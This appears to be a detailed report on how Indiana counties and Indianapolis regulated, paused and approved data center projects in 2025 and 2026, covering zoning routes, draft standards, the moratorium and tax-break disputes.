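Under Marshall County's ban, Decennial would have no permit to apply for. It could ask the commissioners to change the ordinance. It could also seek a use variance, unless the county's rules forbid it, but the hardship test would be difficult to meet on ordinary farmland. The remaining option would be to find a city willing to annex the site.

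### How Shelbyville avoided the county's pause

Shelbyville did this for Prologis. Landowners petitioned the city, the seat of Shelby County, to annex and rezone their land for a data center campus. The common council first voted 5-1 to send the petition to the city's plan commission, according to the Shelby County Post's *Annexation rezoning of parcels of land for potential data center*. Councilman Denny Harrold abstained because his law firm represented the landowners.

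Shelby County Post's *Shelbyville Common Council approves annexation rezoning of land for proposed data center* reported that the council approved the annexation and the rezoning even though the city plan commission had recommended against both. The county commissioners, whose moratorium covered only unincorporated land, had no vote. Prologis still had to submit a detailed plan for the campus, and Mayor Scott Furgeson said several hurdles remained before construction.

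A city may want such a project because it can gain tax revenue and utility customers, while many of the people closest to the site live outside the city and can't vote for its council. The county's rules stop applying once a city annexes the land. Shelby County's draft partly covers this by transferring the bond for removing a data center to a city that annexes the site.

Counties and cities can prevent the problem by adopting the same rules. The Tippecanoe ordinance is written for the county commissioners and the councils of Lafayette, West Lafayette and three towns to pass together. In White County, the town of Chalmers adopted the county's amendment. But any council that wants a data center can refuse to adopt the shared rules.

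### Whether a court could overturn the restrictions

A county's ban on data centers is easier to defend legally if the county has a comprehensive plan and follows the normal procedure for amending its zoning. Jay County lost the *Pro-Eco* landfill case because it had no comprehensive plan. Cass County recorded its plan commission's hearing and recommendation in the text of its ordinance, which would help it answer a challenge to the procedure.

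It is less certain whether Indiana law allows a complete ban. Washington County's commissioners raised doubts about this when they adopted their moratorium, according to Citizen Portal. Spencer County maintains in its ordinance that the legislature has limited local control over some private power plants but not over data centers. That supports a county's power to regulate data centers but doesn't settle whether it can ban them. Spencer County avoids the question by stating that it does not intend to prohibit them.

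A landowner could argue that a ban takes property without compensation. That claim would be hard to win for most farmland, because the owner can still farm it, sell it or use it in other ways the zoning allows. A company that had bought land and spent heavily in reliance on the earlier rules would have a better case, especially if it had filed a complete permit application before the ban.

Huntington County's moratorium has no end date, which makes it easier to challenge in court than a dated one. Madison County lost a 1956 court case over an "interim" ordinance even though that ordinance came up for renewal every year. Huntington's best defense would be evidence of steady work on new rules. Franklin County's moratorium will have lasted 14 months by February 2027, but the county's six public drafts of new rules make it much easier to defend as temporary.

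Strict ordinances carry a different risk. A developer could challenge a particular limit, such as Shelby County's ban on any temperature rise at the property line, as arbitrary or too vague to follow. A county with clear standards can still face a dispute if it rejects a project that meets them, as EnergyRe's complaint against Putnam County showed.

The cost of such disputes came up when Marshall County's commissioners decided to pursue the ban. "I'm tired of paying lawyers," one official said, according to GIANT fm. A ban removes arguments over whether a project meets the county's standards, but a developer can still sue over the ban itself.

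## September 2025 to July 2026: Indianapolis approves projects while it drafts its first rules

Indianapolis's zoning code did not mention data centers, so the city had to decide on each project separately while counties around the state were pausing data centers or writing rules for them. Google and American Tower withdrew their proposals after local opposition. Between March and July 2026, the Metropolitan Development Commission approved three others, from Metrobloks, Sabey and DC Blox.

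### The gap in the zoning code

Planning department staff began researching data center rules in March 2025, when Google proposed a development larger than any they had handled, according to slides in the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment Data Centers Special Use District* (2026). Even without rules, they had to accept and review every application. They compared data centers with uses the code did list, such as warehouses and telecommunications buildings, and used those comparisons to recommend conditions.

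On October 31, 2025, the city's administrator for current planning ruled that a data center did not match any use in the code. According to a March 2026 staff report on the Sabey project by the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026), this meant developers had to either ask for a variance of use or rezone the land to C-S, a flexible commercial district in which the developer proposes the list of permitted uses.

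The choice between a rezoning and a variance determined whether elected officials could stop a project. The district's councilor can "call down" a rezoning for a council hearing and vote, but not a variance.

The gap also made it easier for developers to pass the hardship test for a use variance. In a February report on Sabey, staff at the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026) found a hardship because the code would prohibit the project "solely due to the absence of a listed land use classification." They repeated this reasoning for DC Blox in June. The same reasoning would have applied to a data center on almost any industrial land in the county, so the test did little to screen out projects. Staff also wrote that both projects' operations closely matched light industry, although the administrator had ruled that data centers were not consistent with any listed use.

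Each case went first to a hearing examiner, who made a recommendation, and then to the development commission. Approvals came with "commitments," enforceable written conditions for each site.

### Google in Franklin Township

Google asked the city to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township, on the southeast side, for a data center campus that Mirror Indy (2025) valued at $1 billion. A residents' group, Protect Franklin Township, argued that the campus would use large amounts of water and electricity but offer only a handful of permanent jobs, according to WFYI's *Google backs down from proposed data center after months of community pushback* (2025). In *What's next?* (2025), Filler, one of the group's organizers, told supporters that Google also needed a 40-year exemption from personal property tax, which applies to equipment.

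The opponents lost before both the hearing examiner and the development commission. But because Google needed a rezoning, Michael-Paul Hart, the area's Republican councilor, was able to bring the case to the full council. By the meeting on September 22, 2025, a majority of councilors opposed the project, according to Mirror Indy (2025). Google's lawyer, Joseph Calderon, announced at the meeting that the company was withdrawing. Google did not immediately give a reason, but Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025) noted that the request was expected to fail.

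The withdrawal was an early defeat for Indianapolis Economic Development Inc., a nonprofit that Mayor Joe Hogsett's administration had created that year to bring jobs to the city. But the council did not oppose all data centers. The week before the meeting, Republican councilors Josh Bain and Derek Cahill told Mirror Indy they would consider one in their own districts. Bain had been negotiating with Sabey since that summer.

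### American Tower in Pike Township

American Tower, which owns telecommunications towers, proposed a much smaller project on seven acres of its own land in Pike Township, on the northwest side. The single-story building would have covered 20,000 square feet, had no permanent staff and used about four megawatts, according to Mirror Indy. Neighbors and environmental groups objected mainly to building in an urban forest.

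At a residents' meeting on January 14, 2026, Councilor Leroy Robinson asked American Tower whether it would withdraw its rezoning request while the council considered rules for data centers. The company withdrew the request on February 2, ten days before the hearing examiner was due to consider it, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. American Tower said it had learned that the city was revising its zoning regulations and would rather review the project after the revision was complete. It may apply again.

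The council had begun that work on January 28, when its Environmental Sustainability Committee heard from experts and residents. Opponents of Metrobloks and Sabey also asked for a delay until the city had rules, but both companies went ahead.

### Metrobloks in Martindale-Brightwood

Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, filed its rezoning petition on October 16, 2025, less than a month after Google's withdrawal, according to WFYI's *Metrobloks files re-zoning proposal with Indianapolis for Martindale Brightwood data center*. It planned a $500 million project on a former drive-in theater site in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood. Residents had spent years trying to clean up contamination that railroads and lead smelting had left there, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026).

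The 13.68-acre site would have two buildings totaling about 168,000 square feet and 36 backup generators, according to a staff report by the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026). Metrobloks asked to rezone the site from light industrial to C-S and requested variances for parking, distance from the street and height. The buildings could be 70 feet tall, nearly twice the district's normal limit of 38 feet.

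Staff recommended approval if Metrobloks surrounded its outdoor equipment with sound-absorbing barriers, tested equipment only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and explained how it would measure noise. The city's ordinance had no decibel limit, so the company's noise consultants used federal guidelines and the rules of other Indiana communities to recommend maximums of 55 decibels at the property line of single-family homes and 65 at commercial property. They found that the chillers and generators would exceed those levels without barriers.

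Metrobloks estimated that filling the two buildings' closed-loop cooling systems would take about 66,500 gallons of water in total. It also pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Its chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said the infrastructure money could increase to $20 million, depending on the size of the company's tax abatement, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. A neighborhood leader, Cierra Johnson, called the original pledge "pennies in exchange for our health and well being."

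Reports give different approval dates because the project needed two votes. The development commission postponed its planned March vote, according to WRTV, and approved the rezoning 6-2 on April 1. The council gave final approval on May 4, Indy Politics reported.

The council did not hold a separate hearing on the project. Councilor Ron Gibson, the Democrat who represents the neighborhood, supported Metrobloks and declined to call the rezoning down. Another Democrat, Jesse Brown, tried to remove it from the May 4 agenda, which would have forced a public hearing. His motion failed because only the district's councilor can make that request, according to Anderson. Franklin Township residents had the same formal right to a council hearing, and got one because Hart agreed with them.

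In early April, days after Gibson supported the project, someone shot at his house and left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers," Axios reported. Police had made no arrest by May 4, and in June councilors voted to remove their home addresses from public ethics forms.

### Sabey in Decatur Township

Sabey, a Seattle developer, proposed a $4 billion data center on 130 acres in Decatur Township, on the southwest side, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026). The data center is expected to cover more than a million square feet and use 250 megawatts, more than 60 times as much as American Tower's proposal.

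The city had rezoned this farmland for light industry in 2020 to create a technology park that would bring hundreds of long-term jobs. Sabey kept that zoning and asked for a variance of use and changes to the commitments attached to the rezoning, such as removing a planned retail area. As a result, Bain, whose district includes the site, could not call the project down.

The development commission approved Sabey's project on March 18, 2026. Mirror Indy (2026) described the vote as overwhelming but did not give a tally. Around 90 residents came to protest, and about 75 people, including members of construction unions, supported the project. Sabey's representatives promised work for more than 1,000 construction workers over six to ten years and about 180 permanent jobs.

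The company also projected at least $10 million in property tax over the next decade, doubling after its tax breaks expired. Metrobloks, whose project would cost an eighth as much, was expected to generate about $10 million a year. Either the two estimates are based on very different assumptions about tax breaks or one of them is wrong.

Sabey's commitments included:

- 200-foot buffers on the south and east sides, with earth banks, fencing and evergreens
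- maximum building heights of 30 and 50 feet
- no generator testing between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- water only from a municipal supplier, with a closed-loop cooling system
- a substation built at the company's expense
- no cryptocurrency mining or nuclear plants on the site

Bain said he had focused on securing such protections because he could not force a council vote. Indiana Public Media reported that he pledged his support for the development, but Mirror Indy corrected its headline to say he had not supported it. The planning department later counted him as a supporter when it defended its draft rules.

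Pat Andrews, who chairs the land use committee of the Decatur Township Civic Council, said after the vote that Sabey had avoided a full rezoning "to deprive us of our rights." Google had recently lost its project at the council stage, which fits her suspicion. But the land was already industrial, so a variance was also the simpler route. Residents sued in Marion County court to overturn the approval.

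### DC Blox near Irvington

DC Blox planned a $2 billion campus on part of a former Ford factory site in Warren Township, near the east side neighborhood of Irvington. The original proposal was for up to three buildings totaling 420,000 square feet on 32.4 acres, according to a staff report by the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026). It could use up to 78 megawatts and have 56 backup generators, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis data center clears first hurdle despite Irvington opposition* (2026). The Pennsy Trail, a walking and cycling path, separates the site from an elementary school.

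Like Sabey, DC Blox sought a variance of use on industrial land. It made similar commitments, including a 200-foot buffer along the trail and no generator tests between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. It also agreed to a limit of 65 decibels at the property line and yearly payments for the trail's upkeep. The hearing examiner recommended approval in June.

The site is on the border between two council districts. Hart, who represents one of them, had not taken a position by the June hearing but said DC Blox had been much more open with him than Google had been. Andy Nielsen, who represents the other, opposed the project and cited a survey he had distributed, in which 83% of respondents were against it. Respondents may well care more about the issue than their neighbors do, so the percentage is a poor measure of opinion in the district. Neither councilor could bring the project to a council vote.

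A week before the commission's vote, DC Blox reduced the plan to two buildings and 31 generators and moved them farther from the school. The commission approved it 6-1 on July 15, 2026, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. Heather Rodriguez, who chairs the board that runs the school, had told the commissioners that the application was "a rezoning dressed up as a variance" and belonged before the council.

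| Project | Site | Planned size | Cost | Main request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 468 acres, Franklin Township | – | $1 billion | Rezoning | Withdrawn September 22, 2025 |
| American Tower | 7 acres, Pike Township | 20,000 sq ft; 4 MW | – | Rezoning | Withdrawn February 2, 2026 |
| Metrobloks | 13.68 acres, Martindale-Brightwood | About 168,000 sq ft | $500 million | Rezoning | Commission 6-2, April 1; council, May 4 |
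| Sabey | 130 acres, Decatur Township | Over 1 million sq ft; 250 MW | $4 billion | Variance of use | Commission, March 18 |
| DC Blox | 32.4 acres, Warren Township | Up to 420,000 sq ft and 78 MW before the reduction | $2 billion | Variance of use | Commission 6-1, July 15 |

The approval route and the local councilor's position fit these outcomes better than project size does. Both developers who used variances succeeded, and the one rezoning that passed had the district councilor's support. American Tower withdrew the smallest project, while Sabey won approval for a very large one. Five cases are too few to prove this, and the sites also differed in their existing zoning.

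### What the April draft required

The planning department released its first draft rules on April 21, 2026, 13 months after staff began their research. The commission had already approved the Sabey and Metrobloks data center projects.

Every new data center would need a rezoning to the SU-47 district, so councilors could call down any project. The draft would also weaken the hardship argument that had helped Sabey and DC Blox by adding a data center category to the code. The definition covers server farms, cloud computing and artificial intelligence facilities. It excludes hospitals, telecommunications facilities and computer equipment that is incidental to another business.

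Several of the draft's limits matched commitments Sabey had accepted a month earlier. The draft required a 200-foot setback from protected land, such as homes, schools and churches, and prohibited generator testing between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. Apart from testing, operators could use backup generators only in emergencies, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis proposes data center zoning rules, but critics say protections fall short*. The draft also set a 65-decibel noise limit and required a noise study by an acoustical engineer.

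Developers would also need "will-serve" letters, in which AES Indiana and the water utility, Citizens Energy Group, confirm that they have enough capacity for the project. The letters wouldn't limit how much electricity or water the data center uses. An operations plan would cover cooling, water discharge, noise, and how the company would close the site and deal with the buildings and equipment.

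Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition told WFYI that the draft lacked "meaningful protections" and created a clear path for more data centers. He objected to the noise limit, the continued use of diesel generators and the lack of real limits on building near homes, schools and parks. The Hoosier Environmental Council called the draft a positive step, though it wanted batteries or cleaner engines for backup power. Both groups also urged local governments in Indiana to adopt moratoriums.

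In written comments collected by the Department of Metropolitan Development, many residents asked for a moratorium. Several wanted 1,000-foot setbacks, and others wanted the city to require solar panels. One resident complained that the draft relied on case-by-case approvals and developer-funded studies, without enforceable caps on water or power. That description is fair, although the council could demand such caps for a particular site through the rezoning process.

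Some residents suspected that the department had chosen online information sessions to limit public input. Megan Vukusich, the department's director, told attendees at one session that its purpose was to inform people, not to persuade them to like or dislike data centers.

### The council's unanimous but nonbinding resolution

The council at first preferred regulation to a pause. In January, Brown introduced a resolution asking developers to deal openly with residents and avoid nondisclosure agreements. It stated that the council "would prefer to avoid the need for a total moratorium." Vop Osili, a former council president running for mayor in 2027, compared data centers to power and sewer lines and said Indianapolis would not ban infrastructure.

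On May 4, Brown introduced another special resolution that asked the development commission to stop approving new data centers until the city adopted its standards. The council passed it unanimously at the same meeting where it gave Metrobloks final approval. The resolution cited "unprecedented interest" in hyperscale development and intense criticism of the draft rules, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next*.

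Despite that headline, the resolution only expressed the council's opinion. It did not create a moratorium or amend the zoning ordinance, and under Indiana law only the development commission could propose an amendment to the ordinance's text. Developers could still file applications, and the commission could keep hearing them under the existing code.

Councilors knew when they voted that the measure was not binding. Democrats pointed out that it "does not carry the force of law," and Hart called it "political theater" but voted for it, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. Brown and fellow Democrat Crista Wells wanted a binding moratorium, but a majority of the council had not publicly supported one. The unanimous vote therefore made support for a binding pause look stronger than it was.

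The commission did not discuss a moratorium at its next meeting, on May 6. It continued to consider DC Blox.

### Stricter rules in June

The department twice postponed the commission's hearing on the draft, from May 20 to June 3 and then to July 1. A spokesperson told Axios that staff needed more time to review comments and refine the language.

Anderson (2026) reported in *Indianapolis tightens proposed data center rules after community feedback* that the revised version doubled the required distance from protected land to 400 feet and lowered the noise limit to 55 decibels. It also required an annual report to the commission covering energy and water use, noise and generator tests. A public online dashboard would show monthly electricity and water consumption, peak use and the dates of generator tests. Residents could compare these measurements with a company's promises, but only after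 the data center had opened.

Metrobloks would probably have had to redesign its project under the new distance rule. It plans one building along North Sherman Drive, across from single-family homes. The city's right-of-way there is 58 feet wide, so a building opposite a residential lot would have to stand more than 340 feet back from the street. The site would be only about 770 feet across if it were square.

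The draft's distance requirement applied to the main building. The draft also required walls, earth banks and evergreens around outdoor mechanical equipment, but the noisiest machines could still be closer to homes than the building was. Franklin County's early draft had avoided this problem with a separate setback for such equipment.

Oakes (2026), a resident, warned in the letter *Amended version of the Draft Zoning Regulations for Data Centers* that a company might argue that the 55-decibel limit applied to each machine separately, because it referred to the sound from "any component" of a data center. Ten machines that each produced 55 decibels at the property line would together produce 65. Oakes asked the city to limit the combined noise and to require measurements at several times of day.

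### The July 1 vote

Opponents protested for an hour outside the City-County Building before the commission met on July 1. Inside, residents asked for a 1,500-foot buffer, and some pointed out that Valparaiso was proposing 1,000 feet. They also objected that the draft did not limit the size of data centers or provide for training local departments to deal with a fire, according to Axios' *Proposed Indianapolis data center rules move forward amid protest*.

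The planning department replied in its slides that landowners had a legal right to request zoning changes and that state law limited what the city could regulate. It added that Indianapolis Economic Development had more flexibility to impose conditions, such as requiring a company to pay for all its electrical infrastructure, when it negotiated tax incentives. But a company could avoid those conditions by not seeking an incentive.

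The department also presented its draft as consistent with elected officials' policies, citing state tax incentives, the approval of Metrobloks and a councilor's support for Sabey. This reasoning is partly circular, because officials had approved those projects when there were no data center rules. The department also left out the council's unanimous May request for a pause.

Its final argument was that having no regulations meant "no defined guardrails." That was a good reason to adopt rules soon, since companies could still apply under the old code. But it did not count against a moratorium, which would have stopped new approvals while the city wrote stronger rules.

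The commissioners then raised the noise limit from 55 decibels back to 65, now specified on the A-weighted scale, which allowed ten times as much sound energy as the June version. They said experts needed to assess the frequencies of the sound. Metrobloks' consultants had recommended a limit of 65 decibels beside commercial property and 55 for single-family homes.

| | April draft | June revision | Version sent to the council |
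|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the property line | 65 decibels | 55 decibels | 65 dBA |
| Main building to protected land | 200 ft | 400 ft | 400 ft |
| Generator testing | None from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No change reported | No change reported |
| Water and power | Water plan; letters from utilities | No change reported | Water and electrical-capacity plans |
| Decommissioning plan | Required | Required | Required |
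| Annual report | Not required | Required | Required, notarized |
| Public dashboard | Not required | Required | Required |

The standards sent to the council also kept the noise study and equipment screening, according to Indy Politics (2026). They would not apply to projects already under way, including DC Blox, whose variance was still pending. An existing data center would have to follow them if it expanded.

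Commissioner Brent Lyle tried to delay the vote so that staff could add more of the residents' suggestions. He said the commission had just discussed more than a dozen proposals "that we have not even seen written," WFYI's *Data center rules proposal clears initial vote in Indianapolis* (2026) reported. Brown, who had helped organize the protest, argued that the city should pursue a moratorium instead. The commission's president, John Dillon, went ahead with the vote because the council was waiting for the proposal. The commission voted 5-3 to recommend the rules, and the crowd booed.

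## July to December 2026: Indianapolis pauses new approvals

On July 1, 2026, the development commission voted to send data center rules to the City-County Council as Proposal 238. Residents who wanted a pause instead of rules booed the vote, but it gave the council its first chance to impose a pause, because councilors could amend the proposal. In May they had only been able to pass a nonbinding resolution. Commissioner Brent Lyle tried unsuccessfully to delay the July 1 vote. A delay would have left the council with nothing to amend that month.

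### From announcement to final vote

Council President Maggie Lewis, a Democrat from the west side, announced on July 10 that she would seek a moratorium. Her announcement followed months of protests at city meetings (Anderson, 2026, *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium*).

The council's Metropolitan and Economic Development Committee took up her amendment three days later. More than two dozen residents testified, and all but one supported a pause, Mirror Indy reported. One of them, Martin DeAgostino, said Mayor Joe Hogsett should stop hiding behind the idea that data centers were only a land use issue. Hogsett had said he stayed neutral on zoning decisions, though he is board president of Indianapolis Economic Development, which supports data centers. About 15 minutes later, while the hearing was still going on, the mayor posted a statement supporting the moratorium.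 (WFYI placed the statement after the vote.)

The committee voted 10-3 for the amendment, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against, according to WRTV. Planning department staff, who had argued for their own rules 12 days earlier, told councilors they welcomed the pause.

On August 10 the full council approved the pause 23-1. The only no vote came from Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican who had helped defeat Google's project in Franklin Township and who supported DC Blox's project in his district. One of the council's 25 members did not vote either way, so at least one of the three Republicans who had voted no in committee must have switched to yes. At the same meeting, Democrat Jesse Brown tried to add a proposal to remove members of the development commission, saying some of them had ignored communities when they approved data centers. The council voted 17-7 against considering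 it, according to WFYI's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026).

The pause then went back to the commission because the council had amended the text the commission recommended. The commission's president, John Dillon, told members they could accept or reject the council's text but not amend it. The city had followed the same process in 2021 with rules for development near transit. The council amended those rules on August 9 and the commission approved them on September 1, according to the amendment history in Indianapolis-Marion County's *The Zoning Ordinance* (2023).

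The commission could do little to stop the pause, because the council could override an objection with a second vote and 23 councilors had just voted for the measure. Hart asked the commissioners to send it back anyway. Blanchard (2026) reported that they approved it 6-0 on August 19 with immediate effect, and that about 30 people in the audience cheered.

Seven weeks earlier, the commission had recommended permanent rules instead of the pause residents called for. The mayor appoints most of its members, so his endorsement probably explains much of the change.

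### What the ordinance forbids

The ordinance forbids the "permitting or allowance" of new data centers wherever the commission controls zoning, Indy Politics reported. The pause runs through December 31, 2027 at the latest, according to the July text that Indy Politics (2026) summarized, though WFYI described it as lasting until "at least" that date. The city would have to amend the ordinance again to extend the pause.

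The commission's jurisdiction covers Marion County, so a developer can't avoid the pause by asking a city to annex its land, as the landowners behind the Prologis project did in Shelby County.

In July the committee's three Republicans objected that Lewis's amendment did not define a data center. Hart said this left "a certain level of vulnerability." Without a definition, a developer could call its building a telecommunications site, and the city might have to decide whether the pause covered a hospital's server room.

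But the rules Lewis was amending already defined a data center. In its July 1 slides, the Metropolitan Development Commission defined it as a building or site whose main use is to store, process and transmit digital data, and listed server farms, cloud computing and AI training as examples. The objection was correct only if Lewis's amendment dropped that definition or left it unclear whether it still applied. The council resolved the question on August 10 with a floor amendment that added almost the same definition to the ordinance.

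The August definition has more detailed exclusions than the July version. Both exclude computer equipment that is incidental to another permitted use. The August version also excludes wireless communications facilities, substations, public safety facilities and post offices. But a data center does not qualify for an exclusion just because its data relates to wireless, broadband or emergency communications, according to the text in WFYI's *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County* (2026). This closes a loophole that a telecommunications company such as American Tower could have used.

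The definition has no minimum size, so the pause would stop a building as small as the one American Tower proposed in Pike Township.

The ordinance also directs planning staff to work with experts and residents on permanent rules. Indy Politics lists the subjects they must cover:

- limits on the height of buildings and the ground they cover
- the size of a whole campus
- noise, including low-pitched sound
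- brownfields (land with possible contamination) and underground environmental testing
- plans for testing generators
- electronic waste and other environmental issues

Several items on the new list respond to complaints about the rules the commission recommended in July. Residents had objected that those rules did not limit the size of data centers, and the noise limit used only the A-weighted scale. The new list adds the C-weighted scale, which captures low hum better. Water use, electricity and distance from homes are not on the list by name, but the July rules covered all three, and staff could start from those rules.

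### What happened to the SU-47 standards

When the committee voted on July 13, Proposal 238 contained the pause and SU-47, the special zoning district with the July standards. The adopted ordinance appears to contain the pause and the definition but not the district.

The best evidence that the council set SU-47 aside is Indy Politics' account of the final text, which "reserved" a subpart of section 742-009 for future data center regulations. A reserved section of a legal code is an empty placeholder. The July slides put the special-use districts in section 742-109, so one of the two numbers may be a typing error. WFYI also wrote, in its report on the August 10 vote, that the original proposal "would have created" SU-47. The city's plan to release a new draft ordinance in 2027 is further evidence.

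Indianapolis therefore has no standards to fall back on if the pause expires before the city adopts permanent rules. The zoning code would define a data center but list no district that allows one, so developers would again have to request a flexible commercial rezoning or a use variance. They could also argue, as Sabey and DC Blox successfully did, that the code leaves them no ordinary way to build.

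### Why three projects are exempt

The pause does not stop Metrobloks, Sabey or DC Blox, whose projects the commission approved between March and July. Lewis's July amendment said that existing and previously approved data centers would keep their current zoning, but the final text seems less explicit. On August 10 the council rejected an amendment specifying how the pause applied to approved projects.

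Before the final vote, Commissioner Brian Murphy asked whether a moratorium on "permitting or allowance" could block the three companies' projects, since none had begun construction and each would still need improvement location permits. The commission's attorney, Chris Steinmetz, pointed to section 1109 of the state planning law, which gives applications already filed three years of protection. He said state law would override the ordinance if it was unclear. Dillon added for the record that the three projects "are not involved in this moratorium."

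Section 1109 applies more clearly to Sabey and DC Blox than to Metrobloks, because it lists variances but not rezonings. The council had approved Metrobloks' rezoning more than three months before the pause, and Metrobloks had also requested variances for height, parking and distance from the street. Its project is probably safe too, but an opponent would have more grounds to challenge it.

DC Blox won approval with the least time left before the pause. It announced its smaller plan on July 9 (Anderson, 2026, *Data center developer shrinks east side project days before final vote*), and Lewis announced her moratorium the next day. The committee backed the pause on July 13. The commission approved DC Blox's variance on July 15, five weeks before the pause took effect.

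Even without that approval, the pause would probably not have applied to DC Blox's application, which was already pending. But the commission could still have refused the variance under the old rules. DC Blox would then have had to file again, and a new application after August 19 could not have succeeded before 2028. The July approval removed that risk. Because DC Blox filed in 2026, its project should stay under the old rules until some time in 2029, at least a year after the pause ends.

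The pause came too late for people who live near the three sites. Kevin Nichols of the advocacy group Earth Charter Indiana said at the July hearing that it "should have happened months ago to protect those communities." Brown said the city should have acted in 2025, when Franklin Township was fighting Google, but called the pause "better late than never."

An earlier pause would have helped some neighborhoods more than others. Metrobloks filed its petition 24 days after Google withdrew. In 2026 the city took seven weeks to get from the commission's first vote to its last, so if officials had started work on a pause the day Google withdrew, it might not have been ready before Metrobloks filed.

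A pause in place by the end of 2025 would probably have blocked the DC Blox project, because its case number in a staff report by the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026) shows that the application was filed in 2026. The council's May resolution would have come too late even if it had been binding, because the commission was already considering the project.

### Standards or a pause

Hart preferred clear standards to a moratorium. He told the council that with standards in place, "you could always pick a more restrictive set of commitments," according to Mirror Indy (2026). Although the city had only a draft of its standards, he later told the development commission that it already had a set and could improve on them through negotiations over each project.

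Developers had made some real concessions in negotiations, such as Sabey's buffers and DC Blox's cut in backup generators. SU-47 would also have made it harder for developers to avoid the council by using a variance.

But negotiations depend heavily on the local councilor, as residents of Martindale-Brightwood found when Ron Gibson declined to call for a hearing on Metrobloks. Under SU-47, the district's standards would have protected residents in the same position, but they would not have been guaranteed a council vote. A countywide pause protects them regardless of their councilor's views.

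Some residents also thought the standards were too weak to adopt. In a letter to the Metropolitan Development Commission (2026), one resident acknowledged that the city had doubled the setback and lowered the noise limit, but still asked commissioners to support a moratorium while staff wrote a stronger ordinance. The commissioners raised the noise limit again the next day.

The council could have adopted the version the committee approved in July, which would have paused new data centers and also added SU-47 to the code, ready for when the pause ended. Hart's argument is weak against that version but stronger against the ordinance the city adopted, which leaves nothing in place if the permanent rules are late.

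### The fight over tax breaks

The three approved projects no longer needed the council's permission to build, but their developers all wanted property tax abatements. DC Blox's abatement needed approval from both the council and the development commission, so councilors had a vote that could affect the project.

Tax breaks had already come up at the July 13 hearing. One resident referred to a proposed $100 wheel tax, a local tax on vehicles, and asked why people should pay more "while we give these companies massive tax abatements," WRTV reported. Hogsett's administration supported both the pause and the tax breaks.

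| Project | Tax breaks | Reported cost | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabey | $242 million requested | $4 billion | In negotiation with the city in August |
| Metrobloks | $56 million recommended by city staff | $250 million to $500 million | Listed for the commission's November 18 meeting |
| DC Blox | $113 million requested | $1.4 billion to $2 billion | Withdrawn December 2 |

Sabey's request was the largest, at $242 million according to Blanchard. Indy Politics cited a report of nearly $250 million in incentives that the commission took up the day before it approved the pause. Sabey had told the city to expect at least $10 million in property tax over the next decade. If Blanchard's figure covers the same period, which it may not, the company would save about $24 for every dollar of that minimum it paid.

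City staff recommended tax breaks for Metrobloks on July 10, the day Lewis announced the moratorium. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026) puts the company's planned spending at $250 million, half the figure usually reported for the project. The lower number may leave out servers that tenants would install. The commission moved its hearings on the tax breaks from August 19 to September 16, and Mirror Indy's *Indianapolis data centers, explained* later listed them for November 18. Metrobloks had said its contribution to neighborhood infrastructure would depend on the size of the tax breaks.

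A council committee recommended against DC Blox's request for a tax break on November 9 (Weddle, 2026, *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*). The full council was due to vote on December 7, but the company withdrew the request on December 2. Hart, who supported the project, said he recognized there was "no path forward on votes."

Most of the savings would have gone to DC Blox's future tenants. *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks* (Fenwick, 2026) reported that DC Blox would have saved an estimated $8.9 million on its buildings and $11.6 million on new equipment. Its tenants would have saved $92.5 million, or 82% of the total. Without the abatement, renting space there would cost tenants more, and DC Blox may find it harder to attract them.

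In return for the tax breaks, DC Blox would have put about $28.5 million into a community inclusion plan. If DC Blox builds without tax breaks, the city will collect more property tax and the neighborhood will lose the plan. The variance's conditions, including the noise limit and the buffer along the Pennsy Trail, would still apply.

Withdrawing the tax break request did not cancel the project. DC Blox said it would continue "working with the community," and it could still ask for a different abatement. *DC Blox drops request for $113 million in tax breaks* (Weddle, 2026) described the project's future as uncertain.

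### Writing the permanent rules

On October 9, the city introduced the committee that will study data centers and consider regulations, according to *Indianapolis group will examine data centers, propose regulations* (Cassel, 2026). Hogsett's 2027 budget proposal included $150,000 for the committee's work, about an eighth of what the state agreed to pay Boston Consulting Group for the state's own data center study.

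The Indianapolis Data Center Advisory Committee scheduled five meetings and three open houses through July 2027, and a draft ordinance is due in June, according to Focal News' *Marion County Data Center Zoning Committee Opens Public Input Process* (2026). The site's next report, *Indianapolis Opens Data Center Debate to Residents as Moratorium Holds* (2026), lists four open houses. The first open house took place on December 5. The committee had planned to hold it at the John Boner Neighborhood Center on the east side.

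Visitors could go around five stations on how data centers work, the city's existing rules and the concerns residents have raised. Megan Vukusich, the planning department's director, said she wanted to start by hearing people's thoughts and questions and base later discussions on them. Officials have not said which regulations might result.

Ashley Hooley of Decatur Township said she and her neighbors worried about noise, property values and emissions, though she did not think data centers were "inherently wrong." Stewart Witt of Irvington would prefer no data centers in his community but wanted the committee to fix any gaps in the regulations. Both live in areas with an exempt project, Sabey's in Decatur Township and DC Blox's near Irvington. The permanent rules may have little effect on those two sites unless the companies expand them later. The SU-47 draft would have covered such expansions.

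Hart also objected that the pause would end just as a new council took office. He told the development commission that some councilors in 2028 were "not going to be as educated as the councilors that we have now," while developers would have learned a lot more. He expected the pause to deprive councilors of experience with actual projects.

Whether he is right depends mainly on the schedule. In 2026 the city took 17 weeks to go from its first published draft to the commission's final vote, even with two postponements. If the next draft came out at the end of June 2027 and moved at the same speed, the final vote would be in late October. The current councilors could then write the rules, and their successors would only have to apply them. If the process slipped by more than about two months, the new council would have neither a pause nor standards, unless the current council extended the moratorium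 before leaving office.

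## 2026: how state officials, industry and opponents responded

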